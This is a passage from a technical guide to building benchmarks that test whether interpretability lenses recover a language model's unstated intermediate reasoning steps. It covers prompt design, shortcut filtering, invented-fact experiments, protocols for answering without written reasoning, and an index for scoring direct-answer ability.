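The first three examples in the table come from *iLens* (2026), which tests another lens on the same kinds of tasks. The couplet is from Gurnee and colleagues, and the last two examples are invented.

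| Set | Example | Intermediate | Does the correct answer depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of operations | (2 + 3) × 4 | 5 | Yes, on its exact value |
| Multihop | The color of the planet fourth from the Sun is | Mars | Yes, but perhaps only on a coarser fact |
| Multilingual | Lo opuesto de grande es ("The opposite of big is") | "small" in English | On the meaning, but not on the English word |
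| Poetry | The soldier marched into the night, | "fight" | No, other rhymes work |
| Typo | We drove to the airprot to catch our | "airport" | Hardly |
| Association | She checked the lock three times and left the hall light on. | "fear" | There is no answer to check |

Order of operations is the strictest because multiplying by 4 gives a different answer for every value of the sum, so one question meets all three conditions from the proof. A solver can still avoid computing the 5 by multiplying first, since 2 × 4 + 3 × 4 is also 20. *iLens* also counts the pending operation, multiplication, as a target, but that is a much weaker choice because the prompt contains a multiplication sign.

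The multihop set has the same structure as the builder's own prompts. Replacing Mars with Earth changes the answer from red to blue, but Neptune is blue too, so the color doesn't identify the planet. People who reuse the set also need to know which word to look for. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction* defines the target as the unnamed intermediate and never the answer, whereas *How to track your tangent space* (2026) describes the same set as measuring whether the model has already calculated the correct answer. A lens that skips to the output would do well only if the target were the answer.

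The multilingual prompts meet the rule about absent words mostly because the target is in a different language. "Small" is in neither the Spanish prompt nor the expected answer, "pequeño", but it means the same as the answer, and a person who speaks only Spanish can answer without it. Some targets are translations of words in the prompt, such as "opposite" for "opuesto". Models do go through English at least sometimes. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a similar prompt in Chinese and replaced the English words for "big" with those for "long", the answer changed to the Chinese for "long". But a model may also answer without going through English, so a lens readout that lacks "small" may be correct.

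Poetry has a similar weakness, because the task doesn't force a model to plan ahead. Claude completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the lens showed "fight" at the start of that line. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed Claude's wording earlier in the line, from "coming" to "morning", which is good evidence that the model planned ahead. But a model could instead have planned to end on "light", or put off choosing a rhyme until the last word. The planned word also eventually appears in the output, so it is hidden for only a few tokens.

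In the invented typo example, "catch our" already suggests "flight", so the model can ignore the misspelled word. A stricter version would ask for the number of legs on a "spdier". The answer would depend on the correction. But the prompt would contain all the letters of the intermediate, so a method that recovered the input could unscramble them.

The 102 association prompts, counted after the same reuse, imply an abstract concept, such as an emotion or a genre, but contain no question whose answer depends on it. The invented sentence could suggest anxiety or caution as easily as fear, and the model can write a sensible next sentence without settling on any of these. The set may still help show whether a lens picks up themes, but it can't show that the lens missed a reasoning step.

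### A named variable in place of a word

The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues specifies each task with a *causal model*, a small program that computes the answer from the input through named variables. A method succeeds if it finds a part of the network that corresponds to one of these variables, meaning that changing the part affects the network's answer in the same way that changing the variable affects the program's answer.

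When adding two numbers, one such variable is the carry. For 17 + 25, the last digits add up to 12, so the program writes 2 and carries 1. The tens are then 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 42. For 13 + 25, the last digits add up to 8, the carry is 0, and the answer is 38. If an experimenter puts the carry from 13 + 25 into the calculation of 17 + 25, the tens become 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 while the last digit stays 2, so the predicted answer is 32.

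This prediction is unusually informative because 32 is not the answer to either prompt. If an experiment accidentally transferred the whole answer, the model would output 38. The spider prompt can't distinguish transferring the intermediate from transferring the answer, since replacing "spider" with "dog" and replacing 8 with 4 both produce 4.

The task also requires the carry in the sense used in the proof. The sums 17 + 25 and 11 + 21 have the same tens digits, and their answers end in the same digit, so only the carry makes the answers differ. The main drawback for testing lenses is that no obvious word stands for a carry. A lens might show "1", but a 1 in a readout of 17 + 25 could mean many things. A model may also add numbers by a method that never computes the carry separately.

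The addition and subtraction prompts cover every pair of numbers with one or two digits, in six wordings, for a total of about 75,000. Another task in the benchmark supplies everything the model needs:

> A box is brown. What color is a box?

The prompt then lists four colors, labeled A to D, and the model has to give the letter beside "brown". Some altered versions move "brown" to a different place in the list, and others change the labels. Comparing them can separate the position of the right option from its label.

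### Chained equations

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) generated short chains of arithmetic equations at five difficulty levels. They counted the steps needed to reach the answer, the variables a reader must keep pending until their values appear, and the distractors, which are equations the answer doesn't need.

| Level | Example | Steps | Pending variables | Distractors |
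|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A = 1 + B, B = 2; A = ? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | A = 2 + 3, B = 1 + A; B = ? | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ? | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, C = 4 + 5; A = ? | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2; A = ? | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The counts let a researcher change one source of difficulty at a time. Levels 2 and 3 need the same two additions, but in level 3 the model reads about A before it can work out B. Level 4 adds only a distractor. All values are single digits, and every problem at a given level has the same format, so a researcher always knows where to expect each variable. The actual problems also include subtraction and use random variable names. To stop probes from memorizing sums, the researchers kept expressions used in the training problems, such as 1 + 2, out of the test problems.

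Anyone using these problems with a lens should have the generator reject any problem whose intermediate appears in the prompt or equals the answer. In level 1, the only intermediate is B = 2, which the prompt states. In the level 4 example, the intermediate is 5, but the distractor also contains a 5. Such coincidences are common because there are only ten digits.

Addition also lets a solver skip the intended intermediate. In level 3, A is 1 + (2 + 3), which a solver can regroup as (1 + 2) + 3 to get 6 without computing the 5. Checking the final answer can't reveal which grouping the model used.

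The distractors could serve as a control, because a method should find B more readily than the unneeded C. The published results don't yet provide this control for direct answering. Kudo and colleagues let the models write out their steps and found that the models did most of the arithmetic while writing. Before Qwen2.5-7B had written anything at level 4, the best probe identified B correctly 47.7 percent of the time and C 43.7 percent. Once the model was writing, the probe's accuracy was 100 percent for B and 23.7 percent for C. A model that has to answer at once can't postpone the arithmetic, so a benchmark builder would have to measure the difference again.

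### Generated state machines

A state machine offers similar control without arithmetic. It has a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them, and a program can generate a new machine for every prompt.

In this example, there are four rooms, K, M, P and T. The red door leads from K to M, from M to P, from P to T, and from T to K. The blue door connects K with P and M with T, in both directions. K contains a cup, M a key, P a coin and T a lamp. Someone starts in K, takes the red door and then the blue door. What is in the final room? The route runs from K to M to T, so the answer is the lamp, and M is an intermediate.

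The matched prompt can start in P instead, so the route is P, T, M and the answer is the key. The program can also compute the result of any swap. If P replaces M after the first door, the blue door leads to K and the answer becomes the cup.

No door should lead to the same room from two different starting rooms. If the red door led to M from both K and P, the answer after taking it would be the same for both starting rooms.

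The rules have to name every room, so the prompt can't leave out the intermediate. At best, a builder can mention all the rooms equally often. In this example, the opening list, the door rules and the contents together name each room five times, and only the starting room is named once more. A fair test then checks whether the lens ranks M above K, P and T, which would happen by chance one time in four.

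### Recalled facts and supplied facts

The spider prompt relies on facts that the model learned in training, while the room prompt includes the facts it requires. Each approach avoids a problem that the other has.

When a prompt relies on recalled facts, the builder can keep the intermediate out of the text entirely, which makes a lens readout much easier to interpret. But such prompts can easily be too hard or too familiar for a given model. Good ones are also limited in number, because there are only so many countries and well-known animals.

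When the prompt supplies the facts, a wrong answer can't be due to missing knowledge, and the model can't have memorized a rule that the builder just invented. But the intermediate is then in the prompt, where any mention of it can affect the lens. The task may also turn into a search through the text. To find the lamp, a model has to keep track of which line of the rules applies next, and it might represent that as a position in the prompt rather than as the name of a room.

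Testing a model both with and without the needed facts in the prompt helps explain its failures. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* uses two-hop and three-hop questions that depend on recalled facts. A builder could write a second version of such questions that includes a lookup table for each hop. A model that succeeds only with the tables can combine facts, but it probably lacks some of them or can't retrieve them in time.

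A mixed prompt has some of the benefits of both. An example is "In this game, animals whose names start with S score 7, those that start with D score 4, and all others score 2. The score of the animal that spins webs is". The model has to recall the spider, which the prompt never names, and then apply a rule that it can't have seen before. The matched prompt about the animal that barks has the answer 4, and the builder can make as many new prompts as they want by changing the scores. A single question still requires only the first letter of the name, so the builder should add rules about other properties, such as where the animal lives. Rules about spelling may also be too hard for a small model, because it receives "spider" as a single token and must have learned separately which letter the word begins with.

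## Removing prompts that can be answered by a shortcut

Each of the 330 remaining prompts has an answer that depends on an intermediate the prompt doesn't state. A model may still answer some of them correctly by a *shortcut*, which is any way of reaching the answer without using the intended intermediate. The table shows an example prompt for each of three common shortcuts.

| Prompt | Intermediate | Answer | Shortcut |
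|---|---|---|---|
| The nationality of the founder of Nintendo is | Fusajiro Yamauchi | Japanese | The description alone suggests it, because Nintendo is a Japanese company |
| The number of legs on the animal in Ferrari's logo is | horse | 4 | The question alone suggests it, because 4 is the usual answer |
| The birthplace of the author of *The Trial* is | Franz Kafka | Prague | Texts about the novel often mention Prague |

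### Asking with part of the prompt missing

A *partial-input test* removes part of the prompt that the model should need and checks whether the model still gives the right answer. Removing the animal's description from the Ferrari prompt leaves "The number of legs on the animal is". If the model still answers 4, it could have answered the original prompt without knowing anything about the logo. Removing "the founder of" from the Nintendo prompt leaves "The nationality of Nintendo is", which no longer requires identifying a person.

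*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the usual procedure for large datasets: train a new model from scratch on shortened examples and test it on others. A few hundred prompts are too few for that, but the builder can instead give each shortened prompt to the model under test, in several wordings, and flag the original if the model gives the right answer.

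Deleting the flagged prompts can make a different fixed guess succeed too often. Suppose that of the 100 animals on the builder's list, 45 have four legs, 20 have two, 15 have six, 12 have none and 8 have eight. A model that answers 4 whenever the description is missing gets the 45 four-legged animals right. If the builder drops those, the best guess becomes 2, which is right for 20 of the remaining 55, or 36 percent. Keeping about the same number of prompts for each answer is better, because it limits any fixed guess to about 20 percent.

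A flagged prompt may still be a good one. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes that a successful partial-input test shows that a cue exists, but not that models use it. A model might guess 4 when given only part of the prompt, but identify the horse when given the full one.

Passing the test is also weak evidence. Feng and colleagues showed this with a dataset of sentence pairs, where a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They added a code word to each sentence. Code word A in the first sentence and B in the second meant "follows", A and F meant "contradicts", and A and D meant "neither". Other pairs worked the same way, so no single code word revealed the label to a model that saw only one sentence. A model that saw both could use the code words to get every example right without understanding either sentence.

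They found a milder version of this in SNLI, a widely used dataset of such pairs. A model given only the second sentence was right 70.1 percent of the time. Adding the last noun of the first sentence, an apparently useless word, raised accuracy to 74.6 percent, which means the model now solved 15 percent of the examples that had looked hard.

The spider prompt could have the same weakness. "The number of legs on the animal is" probably suggests 4, and "spins webs" doesn't suggest a number, so the prompt passes both partial-input tests. But a model could have learned that "webs" and "legs" together go with 8.

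### Earlier multi-hop questions

Reading comprehension researchers met these problems years before anyone used such questions to test a lens. Their datasets give a model several paragraphs and a question that should require at least two of them. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) examined HotpotQA, which supplies two relevant paragraphs and eight irrelevant ones with each question. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve protects. The model is meant to combine a paragraph saying that the reserve protects bonobos with another saying that bonobos used to be called pygmy chimpanzees. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so the model can find the answer there without using the paragraph about the reserve.

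Min and colleagues built a model that read each paragraph separately, so it could not combine them. It scored 67 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, when the best published systems scored about 70. People scored 87 with both relevant paragraphs and still scored 82 with one missing. When the researchers sorted 100 bridge questions by hand, only 27 needed both hops.

They also tried to repair the dataset by choosing irrelevant paragraphs that fooled their model. Its score fell from 67 to 47, but recovered to 60 after they retrained it on paragraphs chosen the same way. A shortcut filter therefore removes the shortcuts that one model can exploit at the time of filtering.

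Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, built the filtering into the construction of a new dataset. They explain the aim with a calculation. If a model answers each hop correctly with probability p, it completes k hops with probability of at most pᵏ. If it can guess the last hop without the earlier ones with probability r, guessing is more accurate whenever r is greater than pᵏ. With p = 0.9 and r = 0.7, for example, working through the hops is more accurate than guessing for two hops (0.81) but not for four (0.66). Adding hops therefore favors the shortcut when the last hop can be guessed.

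They began with ordinary single-hop questions and joined pairs in which the answer to one appears in the other. "Who was the first President of Namibia?" has the answer Sam Nujoma, so it can join "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" to make "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" Each pair then had to pass two filters:

1. Trained models had to do poorly on the opening question without its paragraph, which removed questions that they could answer from memory or by guessing.
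2. Trained models had to do poorly on the final question with the intermediate masked, as in "Who succeeded ___?", even though they could read the relevant paragraph and nine others.

Filtering kept only 26.5 percent of the final questions, compared with 74.5 percent of the opening ones. The finished dataset has about 25,000 questions with two to four hops. When Trivedi and colleagues reran the masking filter with models trained on the finished data, it would have kept 79 percent of the final questions, so about a fifth had become guessable again.

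The filters have become even less effective since then. *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) took questions that three recent models answered correctly and deleted the evidence for one hop at a time. The deletion prevented a correct answer only 27.4 percent of the time on MuSiQue and 16.6 percent on HotpotQA. When the models still answered correctly, they may have remembered the missing fact, found it elsewhere in the text or guessed.

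Tao and colleagues then rebuilt 790 of the MuSiQue questions with invented names and complete competing paths. In one example, a manuscript by Evan's son is in Harbor Museum, and one by Evan's nephew is in West Museum. Finding a museum in the text is no longer enough, because the answer depends on which relative the question is about. Deleting the evidence for a hop now prevented a correct answer 94.4 percent of the time, while the models still answered 68.5 to 83.5 percent of the questions correctly when no evidence was deleted.

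This deletion test is close to ideal for prompts that supply their facts, such as the room puzzle. It doesn't transfer directly to prompts like the spider one, which require the model to recall each fact. Remembering that Pohamba succeeded Nujoma would be cheating on a reading test, but it would be a legitimate step in a prompt built on recalled facts. For those prompts, the shortcut to exclude is remembering the answer to the whole two-hop question.

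### Searching for the description and the answer together

In 2024, Sohee Yang and colleagues designed a test to exclude that shortcut. In one of their examples, the model has to name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intermediate is 1984 and the answer is the United States. A model could get this right because many texts mention Johansson and the United States together, or because the United States is a good guess for any question about a country.

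Their method has roughly five steps:

1. Choose pairs of facts that share an intermediate, and write a question for each fact as well as the two-hop question.
2. Leave out cases where a name gives away the answer, as "University of Helsinki" would give away Finland.
3. Search billions of documents from public training collections, and drop a case if the name in the description and the answer appear in the same document.
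4. For each model, drop the cases where it finds the answer from a shortened question, such as one that doesn't mention the person.
5. Score each model only on cases where it knows both single facts. The score is the share of these that it also answers correctly as two-hop questions, without written reasoning.

The search in step 3 would remove the Johansson question. The 7,232 cases that remained cover 17 pairs of relations and four kinds of intermediate.

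The results depended heavily on the kind of intermediate answer. The best models combined about 80 percent of the pairs of facts they knew when it was a country, but about 5 percent when it was a year. They did much better on the hard kinds when they could write out their reasoning, so the difficulty was in combining the facts without doing so. Yang and colleagues also detected the intermediate answer inside the models more often for the kinds of question they answered well.

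Given that last result, a lens that shows no year may well be accurate, even on a prompt whose intended intermediate step is a year.

The reason countries are so much easier is less clear. Training text may often use a country both as the answer to one question ("Where is Lyon?") and as the subject of another ("What is France's capital?"), whereas a year is usually just the answer. The filters could also work better on years, leaving more country prompts that can be answered by a shortcut. A search for shared documents wouldn't detect the vague association in Nanda's champagne example, and few descriptions suggest 1984 as strongly as champagne suggests France.

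The search also works only for distinctive names. "Kafka" is easy to search for, but "webs" and "eight" both appear in millions of documents that have nothing to do with spiders' legs. For prompts made of common words, a benchmark builder has to rely on partial-input tests and later experiments on the model.

### What newer models have changed

Models have improved a lot since that test, and the strongest can clearly now answer questions whose intermediate step is a year. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports that Gemini 3 Pro answers 46 percent of a new set of two-hop questions directly, or 60 percent if the prompt also includes a meaningless count from 1 to 300. GPT-4 answers at most 9.7 percent. Many of the questions have a year as the intermediate step, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in (1900 + the atomic number of rubidium). These scores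 aren't comparable with the earlier 5 percent for years, because the questions are different and the scores aren't limited to cases where the model knows both facts.

These questions avoid shortcuts mostly by design. They connect things that are rarely mentioned together, such as rubidium and the 1937 literature laureate. Each template also has enough possible answers that always giving the most common one would be right less than 5 percent of the time, and the same limit applies to guessing the intermediate.

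The set also leaves out descriptions that work as names. "The 17th US president" is such a common way to introduce Andrew Johnson that a model may convert the phrase to his name immediately. A question about when the 17th US president was born is then closer to one hop than two.

Smaller models, the ones most outside researchers can study with a lens, haven't necessarily caught up. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a very simple two-hop question about birth years. Nearly every model tested answered the one-hop version perfectly, but most stayed near random guessing with two hops. Only the largest, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, reached about 50 percent. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage.

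Stronger models can recall the answers to more two-hop questions directly, without the intermediate step, so a builder who reuses an old prompt set has to rerun the partial-input tests on the new model.

### Inventing the facts

One way to rule out memorized pairs is to make up the facts. No text on the internet connects an invented person to an invented birthplace, so a model that learns two such facts separately has to combine them to answer a question that depends on both. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested this with four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*.

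They made up 693 sets of three names, such as Russ, Hay and Showing, where Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in the city of Showing. They *fine-tuned* (further trained) the models on both facts from each set, with each fact worded 30 ways. For 450 of the sets, the training also included a two-hop question, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", so that the models could learn to combine such facts. They used the other 243 sets for testing.

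The models learned the single facts and could usually combine them in writing, but their direct answers to the two-hop questions were no better than chance. Even the probability they assigned to the correct answer was about the same as for a random answer from the test set.

Having the facts in the wrong order inside the network could explain some failures, but not complete failure. The model has to find Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than the spouse's birthplace, and if facts were stored at random, about half the pairs would be in the right order. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into higher ones, but the model still failed.

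Next, they trained the model to make the intermediate step readable. They rewarded it when a middle layer produced "Hay" under the logit lens at the end of the phrase that described Hay. The model learned to do this for the training examples but not for new ones, and its two-hop answers didn't improve.

The model did succeed when the two facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. But success with a shared document doesn't establish that it used the intermediate step. Balesni and colleagues point out that a model that reads about Russ, Hay and Showing together can learn to go straight from Russ to Showing, the shortcut that invented facts were meant to exclude.

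The most useful result for a benchmark came from questions that combined one invented fact with one real one. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", then asked questions such as when Nadia's favorite language was released. Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model knew more than 99 percent of the invented facts and about 65 percent of the real ones. It answered about 20 percent of the two-hop questions directly. Combining every pair of facts it knew would have given about 64 percent, so it failed on most of those pairs. But because one fact in each pair was invented, the model can't have memorized the pairs, so its successes are strong evidence of two-hop reasoning.

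Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model fails with two invented facts because the intermediate plays a different role in each. In training, the model learns to produce "Hay" as an answer, and separately learns what follows when it reads "Hay". The internal representation that makes it write the name may not be one it can use to look up the birthplace. They say they can't fully explain why a single real fact helps so much.

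Shortcuts may come from pretraining as well as fine-tuning. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models recalled 97 percent of single facts but almost never correctly answered a question like "When was Y's closest friend born?" The researchers then added pretraining sentences that combined two facts for some of the people. Accuracy on the two-fact questions rose to as much as 76 percent for people in those sentences, even those left out of the later fine-tuning, but stayed at 1 or 2 percent for everyone else. They suggest that the extra sentences taught the models associations about particular people rather than a general way to combine facts.

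These models had at most 774 million parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger ones. Still, they show how fully invented facts could mislead a benchmark builder. Such facts would rule out memorized pairs, but if the model never combined them, there might be no intermediate step for a lens to detect.

Prompts with one invented fact seem a better compromise. The builder could fine-tune a model on the fact that Nadia's favorite animal is the spider, then ask how many legs Nadia's favorite animal has. But fine-tuning changes the model, so a lens fitted to the original may need refitting. The animal-scoring game offers similar protection against shortcuts without training, because the prompt states the invented rule.

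### Right answers from wrong intermediates

A model can also complete both hops, get the first one wrong and still give the right answer. If it identifies the web-spinner as a scorpion instead of a spider, it will still answer 8, because both have eight legs. This is a *collision*, in which two intermediates lead to the same answer. A lens that shows "scorpion" would correctly show the intermediate the model used, but the benchmark would mark the lens wrong.

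The builder can compute the collision rate from the table of facts. For an intermediate z and a question q, it is the fraction of the other intermediates z′ on the list for which g(z′, q) = g(z, q). In the list of 100 animals, 7 of the other 99 have the same number of legs as the spider, so its collision rate is 7 percent. The dog's is 44 out of 99, or 44 percent. The average over all the animals is 28 percent.

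The Johansson question has collisions too. The United States also hosted the Summer Olympics in 1904, 1932 and 1996, so 3 of the 29 other years with Summer Games would give the right answer.

These rates treat all mistakes as equally likely, which is usually too optimistic. Someone who misidentifies a web-spinner is more likely to think of a scorpion, which also has eight legs, than a horse. The builder can get a better estimate by asking the model to name the animal, with the question worded in many ways. If it answers "spider" 90 percent of the time, "scorpion" 6 percent and "ant" 4 percent, then 60 percent of its mistakes lead to the right number of legs. If it makes the same mistakes when asked for the number of legs, it will score 96 percent.

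As before, the builder can add a second question, which should distinguish the correct intermediate step from likely mistakes. If the builder also asks whether the animal has a tail and requires both answers to be right, a model that mistakes the spider for a scorpion no longer passes.

### Filtering the builder's prompts

Suppose the builder runs partial-input tests on the 330 prompts, and the tests flag 60. In 35 of these, the model gets the answer from the question alone, mostly because the answer is 4 or another common number. In the other 25, it gets the answer without the words that lead to the intermediate. The builder keeps 40 of the 60 by rewriting them to ask something else about the same intermediate and retesting them. Removing the other 20 leaves 310 of the original 400 candidates.

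The new questions also reduce collisions. Before the tests, 80 prompts had an intermediate that shared its answer with others on the list, and now 55 do.

For each prompt that contains a distinctive name, the builder then searches a public text collection for documents that contain both the name and the answer, and finds at least one for 70 prompts. The builder keeps these prompts, which Yang and colleagues would drop, because a shared document doesn't prove that the model learned the pair, and a later test will check directly whether the model uses the intermediate. The builder marks the 70 to see whether they fail that test more often than the rest.

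When the search finds nothing, the reliability of that result depends on the collection. Most developers don't release their training data, so the search has to use a public collection instead. The real data may include books, licensed archives and text written by other models. Even a complete search could miss a translation, a nickname or a page that refers to Kafka's novel without giving its title. Researchers have found inside trained models direct links between the first and last items of a chain, and the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) concludes that models often rely on shortcuts instead of the intended steps.

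Publishing a benchmark can also create a shortcut, because later models may be trained on its prompts and answers together. To guard against this, the code release for *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* includes the program that generates a related set of fact-combining questions, but not the questions themselves. It also includes a request that users not post the questions publicly.

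## Measuring what a model can do without written reasoning

The 310 remaining prompts have passed the proof and the shortcut tests, but the builder doesn't yet know how many the model can answer. To measure this, the builder has to have the model answer directly, without writing out steps, because written steps would put the intermediate result into the text, where the model could read it back.

A model's score with written reasoning is also a poor predictor of its score without it. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested Claude Opus 4.5 on questions with up to four hops. The model answered 96.8 percent correctly when it could reason in writing first, but fewer than a third of even the two-hop questions when it could not.

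### A protocol for direct answering

A model that only continues text can complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" without any instruction. Chat models tend to explain themselves, so they need to be told to answer directly. Nanda's *nocot-bench* (2026), which tests how well models reason when they must answer directly, tells the model to reply immediately with "Answer:" and then only the number or word. Some of its prompts add that "working through the steps one by one is a failed answer".

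Solved examples show the model how to answer without writing out its reasoning. *nocot-bench* puts between one and ten of them before each problem. Greenblatt normally used ten, but gave Gemini models twenty because this made them much less likely to reason first. In a benchmark for lenses, the examples shouldn't mention any intermediate or answer from the prompt that follows, since the lens might pick up those words from the examples.

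A length limit restricts written reasoning but doesn't rule it out. Greenblatt allowed 20 tokens, which is enough for "The animal is a spider, so 8", and therefore also marked an answer wrong if anything other than a stock opening such as "the answer is" came before it. For an interpretability benchmark, a one-token answer is safer still, because a model that writes a longer answer runs another forward pass for each token and can use the tokens it has already written.

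Hagendorff and Fabi (2025), in *Beyond Chains of Thought*, leave the model almost no room for written steps. In a typical prompt, they tell the model to reply in Polish if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5 and in English if it is smaller, and then give it an unrelated task. The language of the first few words shows which sum the model judged to be larger. GPT-4.5 did best of 18 models, at about 75 percent.

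The design has drawbacks for anyone who needs to know the intermediate value. English was always the wrong choice in the main set, so a model that always switched language would have scored 100 percent. Hagendorff and Fabi also ran a reversed version in which English was right. The models averaged 86.5 percent on it, but a model that never switched would have scored 100 percent. Only a model that does well on both versions has shown that it compared the sums. Even then, choosing between two languages requires just one bit of information about the sums, not the values 11 and 7.

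### Checking for reasoning that nobody sees

Many recent models reason in a separate block before the visible reply, and the company serving the model may not return that block. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting to turn this reasoning off, so Greenblatt wrote the first words of the model's reply for it and counted the answer as wrong whenever any reasoning came back. Greenblatt estimated a slightly less than 10 percent chance that unreported reasoning had seriously inflated Gemini's scores. Two results are evidence against such inflation. Gemini stayed near chance on four-hop questions, which hidden reasoning should have made easy, and a much higher token limit barely changed its scores.

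*nocot-bench* runs three tests on each reply for signs of reasoning. If the provider sends no count of reasoning tokens, the benchmark treats the reply as unchecked rather than assuming it contains no reasoning. A reply with reasoning scores as wrong even when its answer is right. Excluding such replies would be more lenient, but it would let a model raise its score by reasoning only on the problems it found hard. The benchmark records connection failures and empty replies as missing because they provide no evidence about ability.

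Someone who plans to use a lens or probe usually has the model's weights and can avoid most of this trouble. They can end the prompt exactly where the answer should begin and read the prediction for the next token. Any intermediate step must then happen in the activations.

In the builder's first run, the model answers 186 of the 310 prompts correctly. Ten replies contain no answer that the program can recognise. In such cases, *nocot-bench* reports both a low score that counts unreadable replies as wrong (here 186/310, or 60 percent) and a high score that leaves them out (186/300, or 62 percent). A wide gap between the two would mean that the answer format needs fixing before the scores can be relied on.

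### Filler tokens and repeated problems

Models often do better if the prompt adds uninformative text after the question, such as the count from 1 to 300 that Greenblatt used. The model doesn't write this text, so it can't record intermediate results there, but each extra token gives it another position at which to compute, with the same number of layers.

| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
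|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

Repeating the problem several times works about as well, plausibly because a transformer processes text from left to right. In the first copy of the spider prompt, the model processes "legs" before the words that identify the animal, but the whole question is available to it by the second copy. Repetition can also replace worked examples. On questions that asked for the sum of two facts, Opus 4.5 scored 64.7 percent without examples or repetition. Five copies of the question raised this to 84.7 percent. Adding ten worked examples raised it only to 85.7 percent, and Greenblatt doesn't know why.

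Filler tokens and repeated prompts can raise accuracy, but they make it harder for a benchmark builder to know where to apply a lens. With 300 filler tokens, the model might form "spider" while it reads the number 140, and a lens applied at "webs" would miss it. With five copies of the prompt, "webs" appears in five places. The builder would have to choose the reading position again, probably on a separate group of prompts. It seems better to measure without filler first, and to add it only if the model can answer too few prompts without it. Later tests on activations have to use the same version of the text that the builder chooses here.

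### Putting models and tasks on one scale

The builder's 60 percent applies to one model on one set of prompts. *nocot-bench* tries to measure direct answering more generally, and summarizes the result as one number, the No-Chain-of-thought Reasoning Index (NCRI). Its problems cover 19 domains, including arithmetic, sudoku, shortest paths and finding an inconsistent figure in a stack of business documents. Programs generate most of the problems, so the benchmark can present the same kind of task at several levels of difficulty, called *rungs*. The benchmark has 76 rungs in total.

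Every rung has two numbers of its own. The first is a fitted difficulty, b. The second is a chance floor, c, which is the accuracy a model would get by always giving the commonest answer on that rung. A model has a single ability for all the rungs, and the predicted share of correct answers is

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(b − ability)).

The fraction 1 / (1 + exp(b − ability)) is the chance that the model solves the problem without guessing. It is one half when ability equals the difficulty b. In this formula, a model that can't solve a problem guesses, and is right a fraction c of the time. Apart from the guessing term, this is the Rasch model, which educational testers use to place pupils and exam questions on the same scale.

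The rungs called "chain" show how it works. *The NCRI domains*, a companion page with sample problems, describes a chain problem as a starting number and a list of rules to apply in order. If the running value leaves the range from 1 to 20, the model adds or subtracts 20 to bring it back. One of the harder problems starts at 12 and has six rules:

1. Subtract 9 if the number is above 10, and double it otherwise. This gives 3.
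2. Halve an even number, or add 5 to an odd one. This gives 8.
3. Apply the same rule again, which gives 4.
4. Apply it once more, which gives 2.
5. Halve an even number, or add 3 to an odd one. This gives 1.
6. Halve an even number, or add 9 to an odd one. This gives 10, the answer.

The table shows the formula's predictions for a model with an ability of 2 and for a model ten index points higher.

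| Steps in the chain | Difficulty b | Floor c | Chance of solving | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 0.34 | 0.143 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 6 to 8 | 4.83 | 0.286 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 12 | 5.33 | 0.100 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

For the first row, exp(0.34 − 2) is about 0.19, so the chance of solving is 1/1.19, or about 0.84. Including correct guesses, the prediction is 0.143 + 0.857 × 0.84 ≈ 0.86. For the second row, exp(4.83 − 2) is about 16.9, so the chance of solving is 1/17.9, or about 0.056, and the prediction is 0.286 + 0.714 × 0.056 ≈ 0.33.

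Nearly all of the 33 percent accuracy on six to eight steps comes from guessing, so it doesn't show that the model can follow a third of the chains. That level has 14 problems, four of which share an answer. A model that always gave that answer would get four right, and the model in the table should get between four and five. If a benchmark builder ran a lens on the model's correct answers, most would come from problems where the model never reached the intermediate steps. A lower guessing rate also explains most of the drop from 0.33 to 0.13 in the last row, where the chance of solving a problem falls only from about 6 percent to 3 percent.

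The published index rescales ability so that NCRI = 100 + (10/ln 2) × ability, or about 100 + 14.4 × ability. An ability of 2 gives an NCRI of about 129. Each ten-point increase doubles the odds of solving a problem on any rung. On the shortest chains, it raises the odds from about 5 to 1 in the model's favour to about 10.5 to 1. The doubling applies to the odds of solving a problem before correct guesses are counted, so observed accuracy changes by less.

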